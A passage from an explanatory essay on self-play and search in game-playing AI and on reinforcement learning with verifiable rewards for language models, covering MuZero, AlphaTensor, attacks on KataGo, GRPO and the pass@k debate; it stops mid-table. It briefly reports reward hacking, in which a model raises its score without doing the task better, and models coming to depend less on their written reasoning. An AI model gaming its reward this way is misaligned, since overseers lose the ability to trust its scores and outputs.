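*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced the exact rules in AlphaZero's search with a neural network. The program, MuZero, converts the current board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. It predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward from a hidden state and a proposed action. It also predicts a policy and a value for each hidden state, so the search can look ahead without a simulator. The hidden state only has to contain the information these predictions need, so it can leave out other details of the screen.

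MuZero reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on a collection of Atari video games, whose rules are awkward to write down for a planner. Danihelka and colleagues report that MuZero learns faster than AlphaZero in Go but more slowly in chess.

However, MuZero still trained in an exact simulator. Its search didn't use the rules, but its games ran in software that applied them, gave exact results and could easily start again. MuZero therefore removes the need to rewind the real environment during a search, but it still needs a very large number of attempts.

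### No opponent and a trillion moves: AlphaTensor

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices (grids of numbers) the ordinary way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for such shortcuts into a single-player game and trained a program called AlphaTensor to play it.

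The game starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts an array built from three short lists of numbers and stands for one multiplication in the finished algorithm. The player tries to reduce the array to zeros in as few moves as possible, losing one point per move. Reaching all zeros proves the algorithm is correct, so the score is exact.

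For most matrix sizes of interest, a player has more than a trillion possible moves at each step. AlphaTensor's network can't give each one a probability, so it proposes a sample of moves and the search considers only those. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, had worked out how to evaluate and improve a policy from such samples. The set of moves can therefore be enormous, as long as the network's samples include good ones. Jang mentions a further difficulty with text, which is that a language model rarely samples the same continuation twice, so visit counts carry little information.

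AlphaTensor had no opponent, so it also needed another source of varied problems. Fawzi and colleagues began each game by rewriting the same problem in randomly chosen coordinates, which changes the numbers but not the minimum number of moves. They also made practice problems by choosing moves at random and adding up their arrays. This gives a problem with a known solution, whereas finding the moves that reduce a given array to zero is hard. Training on the practice problems and the real ones together worked much better than training on either alone. They trained one network on many matrix sizes at once, and what it learned on one size helped with others.

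AlphaTensor, which has no opponent, found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is applied twice. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the multiplications for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. The loop therefore doesn't need an opponent if it has another source of problems and a score that still distinguishes good solutions from better ones.

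### No reward to start from: Montezuma's Revenge

Self-play gives the learner successes and failures to compare from the first game, because even when two random players meet at Go, one of them wins. Jang says in his interview that about 50,000 of these random games on a 9 × 9 board are enough to train a fairly good value function, and that much of what the network learns carries over to the full board. He recommends getting accurate values this way before using much computation on search.

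The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge offers no such start. The player has to climb down ladders, jump over a rolling skull and reach a key before scoring any points, and random button presses almost never get that far. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, which outplayed people at many other games, scored zero. If every attempt scores zero, the scores give neither reinforcement nor a search guided by learned values any basis for favoring one action over another.

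Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber introduced in 2019, solved this by keeping an archive of the situations it had reached, grouping similar screens together. It repeatedly chose one, restored the game to that moment, tried random actions from there, and added any new situations to the archive. This let it progress through the game without points to guide it. Afterwards the researchers trained a network to imitate the best routes, with some randomness added so that the network couldn't just memorise the button presses. The network averaged more than 43,000 points, nearly four times the previous best result.

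This method combines search and imitation as expert iteration does, but chooses where to search differently. It compensated for the missing reward by relying heavily on another condition, a simulator that can return to any earlier moment. A later version instead trained a policy to travel back to the chosen situation, which removes the need to restore the simulator but requires extra learning.

### Hidden information and circular strategies: AlphaStar

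In the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, players see only the parts of the map near their own units. A search like AlphaGo Zero's can't start from the current position because the player doesn't know all of it. The game also has strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and this can keep simple self-play from improving.

In rock–paper–scissors, a learner can beat its previous version every time and still make no progress. Suppose it always plays rock. Training against a copy of itself teaches it to play paper, the next round teaches it scissors, and the one after that returns it to rock. An evenly matched opponent is therefore not enough, and the learner must also keep beating its earlier strategies.

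DeepMind's AlphaStar, published in 2019, didn't use tree search. It began by imitating human games, which alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players. It then learned by reinforcement in a league that contained its own past versions and specialised opponents called exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses in the main players. The main players played more often against opponents that beat them. Throughout this stage, training also penalised the policy for straying far from human play, so that it explored sensible strategies. The final program ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

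Jang describes a related method, neural fictitious self-play, in which other policies replace search as the source of training targets. It trains separate policies to beat individual fixed opponents in a league, then uses them to train a single policy to respond well to all of those opponents. However, training each opponent-specific policy takes a full reinforcement-learning run.

### Gaps in coverage: the attacks on KataGo

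A network learns only from the positions in its training data. Jang compares this with teaching a car to stay on the road, where the data should include examples of drifting off course and recovering as well as perfect driving. But the data can be too broad. In one experiment, he repeatedly searched old positions again with the latest network and trained on the results. This worked when the network might still reach those positions, but training on positions it would never reach wasted its capacity.

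An opponent can seek out the positions that self-play missed. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to do this against KataGo. They used an AlphaZero-style loop, but each attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself. During its search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker began to win.

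The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early. KataGo controlled most of the board but had left some of the attacker's stones on it. Human players would have treated those stones as dead, but under Tromp–Taylor rules the territory around them didn't count for KataGo, so it lost. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

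Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing was safe, and trained a new attacker. This one led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

| Version of KataGo | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule | None | 100% of 1,048 games |
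| With the passing rule | 4,096 visits | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| Without the passing rule | 10 million visits | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Extra search reduced the losses but didn't prevent them, presumably because the search relied on the same mistaken value function throughout the tree. The ring attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to win with it unaided.

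The attackers play badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet they beat KataGo, which beats professionals. These results form a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors. Some researchers had expected such circles to become rare in Go at high levels of skill. Self-play had made KataGo extremely strong against normal opponents without exposing this weakness.

Training KataGo on examples of the attack helped only partly, and Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained. In 2024 several of the same researchers tested more defences, including repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended version, mostly with variations on the ring. A system can evidently be strong on average and still be vulnerable to attack, and more self-play doesn't automatically fix this.

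### Can the loop do without tree search?

AlphaStar improved without tree search, but it started from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a program that started from random play and used no search in training or in its test games. Its single network estimates the value of each of the 362 possible moves. The policy comes directly from those estimates, with higher-valued moves getting higher probabilities.

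After each move, QZero adjusts its estimate of that move's value towards the negative of the next position's estimated value for the opponent. Better estimates produce a better policy, which changes the estimates again. This is still policy improvement, but it uses positions one move ahead in games already played instead of building a search tree. QZero stores up to 150 million moves and learns from them repeatedly.

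The network needed some contact with real results before it could learn from its own estimates. In three attempts, its outputs collapsed to identical values and never recovered, because each estimate was learned from others that were equally meaningless. Liu and Wang then added an "ignition" stage in which the network learned directly from the final results of games, and all three attempts with this stage succeeded.

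QZero trained for five months on seven graphics cards and reached 5 dan on an online Go platform, the level of a strong amateur. Liu and Wang's claim that this is comparable to AlphaGo refers to AlphaGo's network playing without search.

| Player | Approximate Elo rating |
|---|---|
| QZero | 2,000–2,100 |
| AlphaGo's network without search | 2,200 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
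| Top human professionals | 3,600–3,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

These ratings come from different groups of players, so small differences mean little. The gap of about 1,000 points between QZero and AlphaGo Zero's network is large, but AlphaGo Zero trained with far more computation. QZero was still improving steadily when the experiment ended, and nobody knows how strong it would have become.

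Other games provide stronger evidence that deep search is sometimes unnecessary. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's results on Atari with a program that acts directly from its policy network. The program learns to predict the consequences of actions to help with training, but it doesn't search deeply. Many Atari games reward quick reactions more than long calculations, which may explain why search adds less there than in Go.

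QZero shows that a program can start from random play and learn to play Go well without tree search, but not that such a program can reach superhuman strength or would do so with less computation than one that uses search. Liu and Wang leave open whether learning or search makes better use of computation. Their program also kept most of Go's other advantages, including exact scores, an evenly matched opponent and an almost unlimited supply of games.

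## What do language models gain from training on their own checked answers?

Most language models that learn from their own attempts do so without tree search. In the simplest method, the model writes many answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The updated model then answers more questions. This method selects among finished answers instead of looking ahead from each move.

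### Keep what works, train, repeat

Researchers at Stanford University and Google published an early version, STaR ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), in 2022. Their model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer and prompted it for reasoning that led to that answer, so harder questions also produced training examples. In 2023 Google DeepMind's ReST-EM applied a similar cycle to mathematics and programming problems, with larger models and many samples per problem. Its gains faded after a few rounds as the model began to overfit a limited set of problems.

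Training a model on its own checked answers is expert iteration with a very simple expert, the model combined with a checker. Suppose a model answers a question correctly a quarter of the time. If it writes 16 answers and a checker removes the wrong ones, at least one correct answer remains 99% of the time. The model with a checker is therefore much better at this question than the model alone, and training on the correct answers gives the model some of that advantage.

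STaR and ReST-EM discard wrong answers, so the model never learns directly what to avoid. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) can also learn from wrong answers. An automatic check gives each answer a reward, and training raises the probability of answers that scored above average and lowers the probability of the rest.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company applied reinforcement learning to a *base model*, which has been trained only to predict text, and skipped the usual step of first training it to imitate worked solutions. It called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

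In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. For mathematics, a fixed rule compared the final answer with the known one. For programming, a compiler ran the code against tests. A smaller set of rules rewarded the model for separating its reasoning from its final answer. DeepSeek didn't use a learned model to score the reasoning because it had found that such scorers are susceptible to reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its score without doing the task better.

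The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation (std) cover all 16 rewards. The result, A, is called the advantage. Leaving out a few refinements, training moves the weights in the direction

(1/16) · Σ A(i) · ∇ log π(i)

where π(i) is the probability that the policy gives to answer i, and ∇ marks the direction that raises its logarithm. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

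Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Other groups work out as follows:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
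| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer and strongly discourages a rare wrong one. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward.

The refinements keep each update small. GRPO stops rewarding a change once an answer's probability has moved by more than a set ratio, and it penalises the policy for drifting from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest policy every 400 steps.

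The model produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%.

The answers also grew much longer. The model began to check its work, try other approaches and return to earlier steps, and at one stage it suddenly used the word "wait" far more often. At training step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Part of the gain therefore comes from using more computation on each answer, which the model had learned to do well.

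R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training the released model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language, though this reward slightly lowered performance.

### One verdict for a whole solution

AlphaGo Zero had a detailed target for every move, but R1-Zero gets only one score for a whole solution. Every token in a 10,000-token solution therefore gets the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake halfway through and later corrects it, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. Training also discourages the sound first half of a solution that fails near the end.

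Eric Jang's Go program stopped improving because of the same problem when it learned from the winner's moves. GRPO reduces this problem by comparing 16 answers to the same question, much like playing 16 games from one position, and subtracting their average result from each result. Useless steps appear in both correct and wrong answers, so their effects partly cancel out over many groups.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding correct final answers is enough to encourage sound reasoning on average, if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound, and that sound solutions give the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. In a large group,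 sound solutions get an average advantage of about +1.46, and flawed ones get about −0.36.

The proof treats each solution as a whole and assumes that the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting the reasoning off at successive points and measuring how much the probability of the final answer changed. If the answer was already fixed before the reasoning began, the cuts did not change its probability.

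During RLVR, a model with 3 billion weights became less dependent on its written reasoning in 19 of 40 types of puzzle. Its dependence rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the puzzles where reasoning mattered least after training, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. RLVR evidently reinforces whatever produces correct answers, which on some tasks isn't the written reasoning.

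Sampling is also a weaker way to find improvements than tree search, because the model has to write a complete correct solution before training can reinforce it. (DeepSeek also tried tree search, without success.)

### When every attempt fails

*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

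| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 16 | At least one success in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 10% | 81% | almost 100% |

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time therefore has about a 92% chance of counting as solved at k = 256, but a training group of 16 answers has only a 15% chance of containing a correct one. In the other 85% of groups, every advantage is zero.

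*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a group of sampled answers is most likely to contain both successes and failures when the model has a 50% chance of solving the problem. On much harder or easier problems, most samples are wasted. Self-play keeps the win rate in Go near 50%, but a fixed list of mathematics problems can leave the model with no successes to learn from, as in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

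### New ability, or the same ability more reliably?

The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% has two possible explanations. Training may have taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have made the model reliably solve problems that the base model solved only occasionally. Researchers call the second effect sharpening.

One way to tell them apart is to compare pass@k at large k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of up to 32 billion weights with their RLVR-trained versions. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

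In one training run, the model's success rate on a single attempt at the training problems (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell. The base model could also solve almost all the AIME problems that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues found that the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model's existing solutions more likely and narrows the range of problems it can solve.

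Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. A distilled model beat its base model at every k tested. The stronger model's solutions included methods that the base model rarely or never found on its own.

Pass@1 is like the strength of AlphaGo Zero's network playing alone, and pass@256 is like its strength with search, as long as a checker can pick out the right answer. In AlphaGo Zero, both strengths rose together, so each round of training began with a stronger search. If RLVR raises pass@1 but lowers pass@256, the model will have fewer correct answers to hard problems to learn from in later rounds.

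Sharpening can still be very valuable to someone using the model, because an answer that turns up once in 256 attempts is useless unless something can identify it. A proof checker can identify a correct formal proof, but most questions people ask have no such checker.

### Does pass@k measure ability?

Critics of Yue and colleagues object that a model given enough guesses will hit a numerical answer by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed among them at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average, but would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts (its pass@1,024).

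*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a chosen share of the answers is correct. This removes most lucky guesses and changes how RLVR methods rank. But a high threshold mainly measures reliability, which both sides agree RLVR improves.

Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses. They read one base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program has almost no chance of passing every test. Guessing may exaggerate the base models' lead in mathematics, but it doesn't explain the programming results.

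Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT is "chain of thought", the written reasoning). A second language model judges the reasoning, and a solution counts only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model beat its base model at every K up to 1,024.

This measure works only if the judge can recognise bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this on 720 correct solutions. In one version of each, they changed a number in the middle of the reasoning and left the final answer unchanged. The judge that Wen and colleagues used approved 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. Two larger judges approved both versions equally often, and their approval rates fell sharply only when the final answer was wrong.

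Each altered solution contained only one small error, so a judge might still catch reasoning that is wrong throughout. The measure also distinguished older base models from trained ones. But the audit undermines much of the evidence that this difference reflects sounder reasoning.

Taşaltı and colleagues also found that allowing longer answers could raise pass@64 by more than 50 percentage points. A model that runs out of tokens gets no credit, even if it was about to reach the correct answer. Comparisons between base and trained models therefore depend on how many tokens each model is allowed.

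### How training loses solutions

Rewarding correct answers can make some problems unsolvable because it can make rare but correct methods even rarer. Suppose a problem has two correct methods, and the model uses one in 10% of its attempts and the other in 1%. A group of 16 attempts contains the common method at least once 81% of the time and the rare one 15% of the time, so training reinforces the common method much more often. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the rare method can become less likely even though it works.

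This does no harm if the common method keeps working. But what the model learns on one problem affects its approach to others, including problems that only the rare method solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes the related point that a small sample of answers to a borderline problem may contain few or no correct ones, and training can then make the model settle on a wrong approach. Settling on one approach helps with easy problems, but the model needs to keep trying different approaches on borderline ones.

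*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured these losses in a model with 7 billion weights. The model trained for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems, writing eight answers to each problem in every pass. The share of problems with at least seven correct answers grew from 16% to 64%, so most of the later training was on problems that the model had nearly mastered.

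Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after five passes would have kept nearly all the gain in pass@1 and avoided much of the loss in pass@256.

The totals also hid some gains. Early in training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of these changes must be luck. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the unchanged base model would also solve some of its earlier failures if it were tested again.

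A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing total scores. Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight of the model's answers had failed, and pass@256 on harder tests rose above the base model's. GRPO gets no training signal from such groups, so they gave every failed answer a negative reward. This lowers the probability of the wrong answers the model had tried and leaves more for answers it hadn't tried.

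Their final method combines this with a little training on other problems. It raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The exam has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems. On three larger test sets, the method roughly matched the base model at k = 256 and beat it at k = 1. However, its pass@1 was somewhat lower than GRPO's on most of the tests.

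This is the best evidence here that a model can expand the range of problems it can solve by training on its own attempts. It comes from one model and one training set, and the clearest gain is small. Still, it shows that the decline in pass@256 depends on which problems training emphasises, so RLVR doesn't have to cause it.

### Training longer and sampling more

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the experiments they examined were too short. Researchers on NVIDIA's ProRL project suspected that earlier runs had stayed within a single field and stopped before real exploration began, so in 2025 they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for thousands of steps on several kinds of task. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new patterns of reasoning after training, but also some loss in pass@k.

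ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued training from that point with 512 answers per question instead of 16. If a correct method has a 1% chance of appearing in each answer, it will be missing from 85% of groups of 16 but only 0.6% of groups of 512. In their analysis of a simplified, one-step version of RLVR, an update can lower the probability of correct answers that were not sampled. A larger sample helps because it misses fewer of these answers.

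| Training after step 3,000 | Extra hours | Mathematics score | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 |
| 16 answers per question | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 |
| 512 answers per question | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 |
| 512 answers per question | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 |

Larger groups also wasted a smaller share of their samples. With 16 answers per question, 41% of samples came from groups with both successes and failures, compared with 62% with 512. The plateau was therefore partly due to too little exploration. But the later gains were small, and they were measured on single attempts, so they don't show whether the model could solve a wider range of problems. Yue and colleagues had tried a smaller increase, from 8 answers to 32. This improved pass@k slightly, but the trained model still did worse than its base model at large k.

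Generating more samples takes more computation, so other researchers try to direct the sampling. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a model with RLVR, then uses it to guide the training of a new model from the same base. In each group of 16 answers, the new model writes 15 without the guide. In the last one, the guide replaces any token to which the new model assigns a high probability and the guide a low one. The guided answer is used only if it is correct, and the guidance ends after 60 steps.

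Using the model's own earlier training as a guide improved accuracy, and the model reached that accuracy in fewer steps than when it started without a guide. The method therefore needs no stronger teacher, but it does need a successful first run. Faster learning also doesn't show that the model can solve a wider range of problems.

### A few solutions from a teacher

The largest gains in pass@256 come from the study by Cai and colleagues, published in June 2026. They worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion weights and repeated three steps:

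1. Sample 256 answers to each training problem to find out which problems the model solves easily, rarely or never.
2. Take 20 to 43 problems from the last two groups, and train the model on a teacher model's solutions to them.
3. Run ordinary GRPO on a range of problems that includes the hardest ones but still produces enough successes.

After three rounds, average pass@256 on three test sets was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points on average. In total across the five models, the number of test problems unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350.

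The teacher wrote only 60 to 103 solutions per model. So few examples can matter this much because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If the chance that an attempt succeeds with a particular method rises from 0.01% to 1%, the chance of at least one such success in a group of 16 rises from about 0.2% to 15%. GRPO can then reinforce the method until it becomes common.

But because a teacher helped, the study can't settle the dispute about whether a model can go beyond its base model by learning from its own checked answers. Some of the new methods may have come from the teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation expands a model's range. Cai and colleagues compared their full method with the base models and with ordinary RLVR. They didn't report a version with the teacher's solutions alone, or one with the same choice of problems and no teacher,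 so the results can't show how much each part contributed.

A small model can get help from a larger one, but the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from, so its help would have to come from solutions written by people or found by a search that uses more compute.

The size of the gain is also open to doubt. One of the five starting models, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, scored 0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem and 16.7% with 256. DeepSeek had reported 86% for the same model. The study's setup probably cut off or misread many of its answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in a form that the setup accepted. Ordinary RLVR also gave uneven results. It raised one model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the new method did, and lowered another's from 20% to 10%.

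### Where the dispute stands

Two studies from November 2026 show how far researchers still disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a 1-billion-weight model through 13 stages of training on school-level mathematics. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. By the test that Yue and colleagues used, the rise in pass@256 is a small expansion. Bangera and Gupta nevertheless call it sharpening, since the base model could already solve nearly all the problems. They also trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning errors from the model's internal activity, and these worked about equally well at every stage. This suggests the model didn't get better at representing errors, though it may have changed in ways the classifiers didn't measure.

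*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes the question as still under debate and offers a way to reconcile the results. RLVR usually keeps a model close to its base model, but long training on difficult problems can move it further away. This helps in unfamiliar fields where the base model struggles, though it can also make the model forget how to solve easier problems. In mathematics and programming, where base models have already seen a lot of material, long training may add little and reduce the range of solutions.

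Under this account, both sides may be right about the cases they studied. Ordinary RLVR on familiar problems mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, but somewhat reduces their variety. It can also produce new solutions, especially when training concentrates on problems at the edge of the model's ability. It is not yet known how far that can go without a teacher. The models in these comparisons had between 1 and 32 billion weights, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion. The balance between new and lost solutions could be different at that size.

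## Why has tree search over text been hard, and where does it help?

An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek tried to train a language model with AlphaGo Zero's method and gave up. The team prompted the model to mark the steps of its reasoning with tags, so that each step could serve as a move. A value model trained beforehand guided a Monte Carlo tree search through these steps to an answer. The team then trained both the policy and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

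DeepSeek gives two reasons for dropping tree search. First, text has far more possible continuations than chess, so the team limited how far the search could extend each node, which could trap the model in mediocre solutions. Second, the value model guided every step of the search, and the team found it hard to train one that judged single steps well. Tree search with a value model trained in advance could still improve answers at the time of use, but DeepSeek couldn't get the value model to improve round after round by learning from the search, as AlphaGo Zero's did. DeepSeek adds that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

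DeepSeek also gave up on process reward models, which are trained to score the intermediate steps of a solution. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder to tell whether that step is correct. Labels from other models may be poor, and people can't label enough steps. Reward hacking adds more work, because the reward model then needs retraining. DeepSeek found these models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra resources in large-scale training.

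### How text differs from Go

A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, which gives about 130,000 two-move continuations. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion two-token continuations. That count overstates the difficulty, because the model gives most tokens almost no probability. AlphaTensor handled over a trillion possible moves by searching only a sample of them.

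A single token rarely decides anything in an argument, so a useful move has to be longer, and a model almost never writes the same long move twice. If it gives each token it writes a probability of 95%, a particular 256-token move has a probability of about two in a million.

Eric Jang points out in his interview with Dwarkesh that visit counts are therefore a poor guide for a search over text. A program can make them useful again by sampling a few steps and revisiting only those, but the search then can't find a good step that the sample missed.

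Those few steps may also be duplicates. In Go, as Jang notes in the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and a program can merge those branches. In text, "Let n be the number of apples" and "Call the number of apples x" express the same thought, but a simple search treats them as separate branches. If every set of eight sampled steps contains only three distinct ideas, a tree three steps deep has 512 paths but only 27 different lines of thought.

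Search depth is a separate difficulty, because a half-finished argument is harder to judge than an unfinished game of Go. It may be correct so far but not lead to a solution, or it may contain a mistake that the model will later fix. Its value also depends on how well that particular model would finish it.

Jang thinks AlphaGo Zero's selection rule might be too greedy for reasoning, favoring obvious thoughts that are correct but don't solve the problem. He expects tree search to work better in mathematics, where you can often back up and compare paths, than in a business negotiation. He also thinks some form of forward search may return.

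A language model can work well with tree search when these difficulties are absent. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.7 billion weights on board games written as text. For chess, it learned from the evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish to list the legal moves with a winning chance for each. It also learned to predict the position after each move, so the search didn't need a separate chess program. With tree search, the model reached grandmaster level by considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. Each chess position has a short list of distinct moves, and Stockfish's evaluations were reliable values to learn from.

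### Making trees practical

Researchers have adapted tree search to text in three main ways. They put many tokens in each node, sample only a few continuations from each node, and estimate a node's value by having the model finish the answer several times. The last method needs no learned value model if a checker can mark the finished answers.

Estimating a step's value by sampling completions takes a lot of compute, though. Suppose one step leads to a correct answer 50% of the time and another 60% of the time. Separating them by two standard errors takes about 200 completions of each. R1 used about 8,800 tokens per problem on a set of competition mathematics, so judging a step this precisely halfway through a solution would take nearly 900,000 tokens. AlphaGo Zero estimates a position's value with a single pass through its network. Text searches have to use far fewer completions, which makes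 their value estimates noisier.

Early results were nevertheless promising. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) had GPT-4 propose several next steps and judge which to pursue. On a puzzle that involves combining four given numbers to make 24, GPT-4's success rate rose from 4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 74%. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a tree lets a program drop a bad step early instead of choosing only among finished answers. This is most useful in planning, where an early mistake can make recovery impossible. But the survey warns that a tree doesn't guarantee recovery from errors. A wrong judgment may cause the search to drop the correct branch.

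In January 2025, Microsoft researchers reported making the full loop work on a small scale. Their system, rStar-Math, used tree search to find solutions, then trained a 7-billion-weight model and a step scorer on them, repeating the process for four rounds. When the model also used search while answering, its score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 58.8% to 90.0%. The same month, DeepSeek released a model of the same size that scored 92.8% without tree search. That model had learned from R1's solutions, so the comparison wasn't a fair test of search, but it gave users a simpler way to get similar results.

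### Trees inside reinforcement learning

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, used tree search to continue training the 1.5-billion-weight model from NVIDIA's ProRL project, which had stopped improving. Each node held 256 tokens and had eight sampled continuations. A path could contain up to 64 nodes, or 16,384 tokens. The search repeats three steps:

1. Extend paths until they reach an answer or the length limit, and check the answers.
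2. Pass a reward of +1 back along a correct path. If every path failed, pass −1 back along the one in which the model was most confident. Later steps receive a larger share.
3. Compare all the unexpanded nodes in the tree. Continue from one whose parent has a good record, with a small bonus for depth.

A step that has appeared in a correct solution never gets a negative value, because later failures may have other causes. Training then uses a separate value for each step instead of one value for the whole answer. DeepSearch therefore doesn't need a learned value model, which had caused trouble for DeepSeek, but it does need problems with checkable answers. To save computation, Wu and colleagues searched only on problems where the model had failed all four trial attempts.

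| Further training | GPU hours | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70 |
| Ordinary RLVR, 325 steps | 326 | 61.78 |
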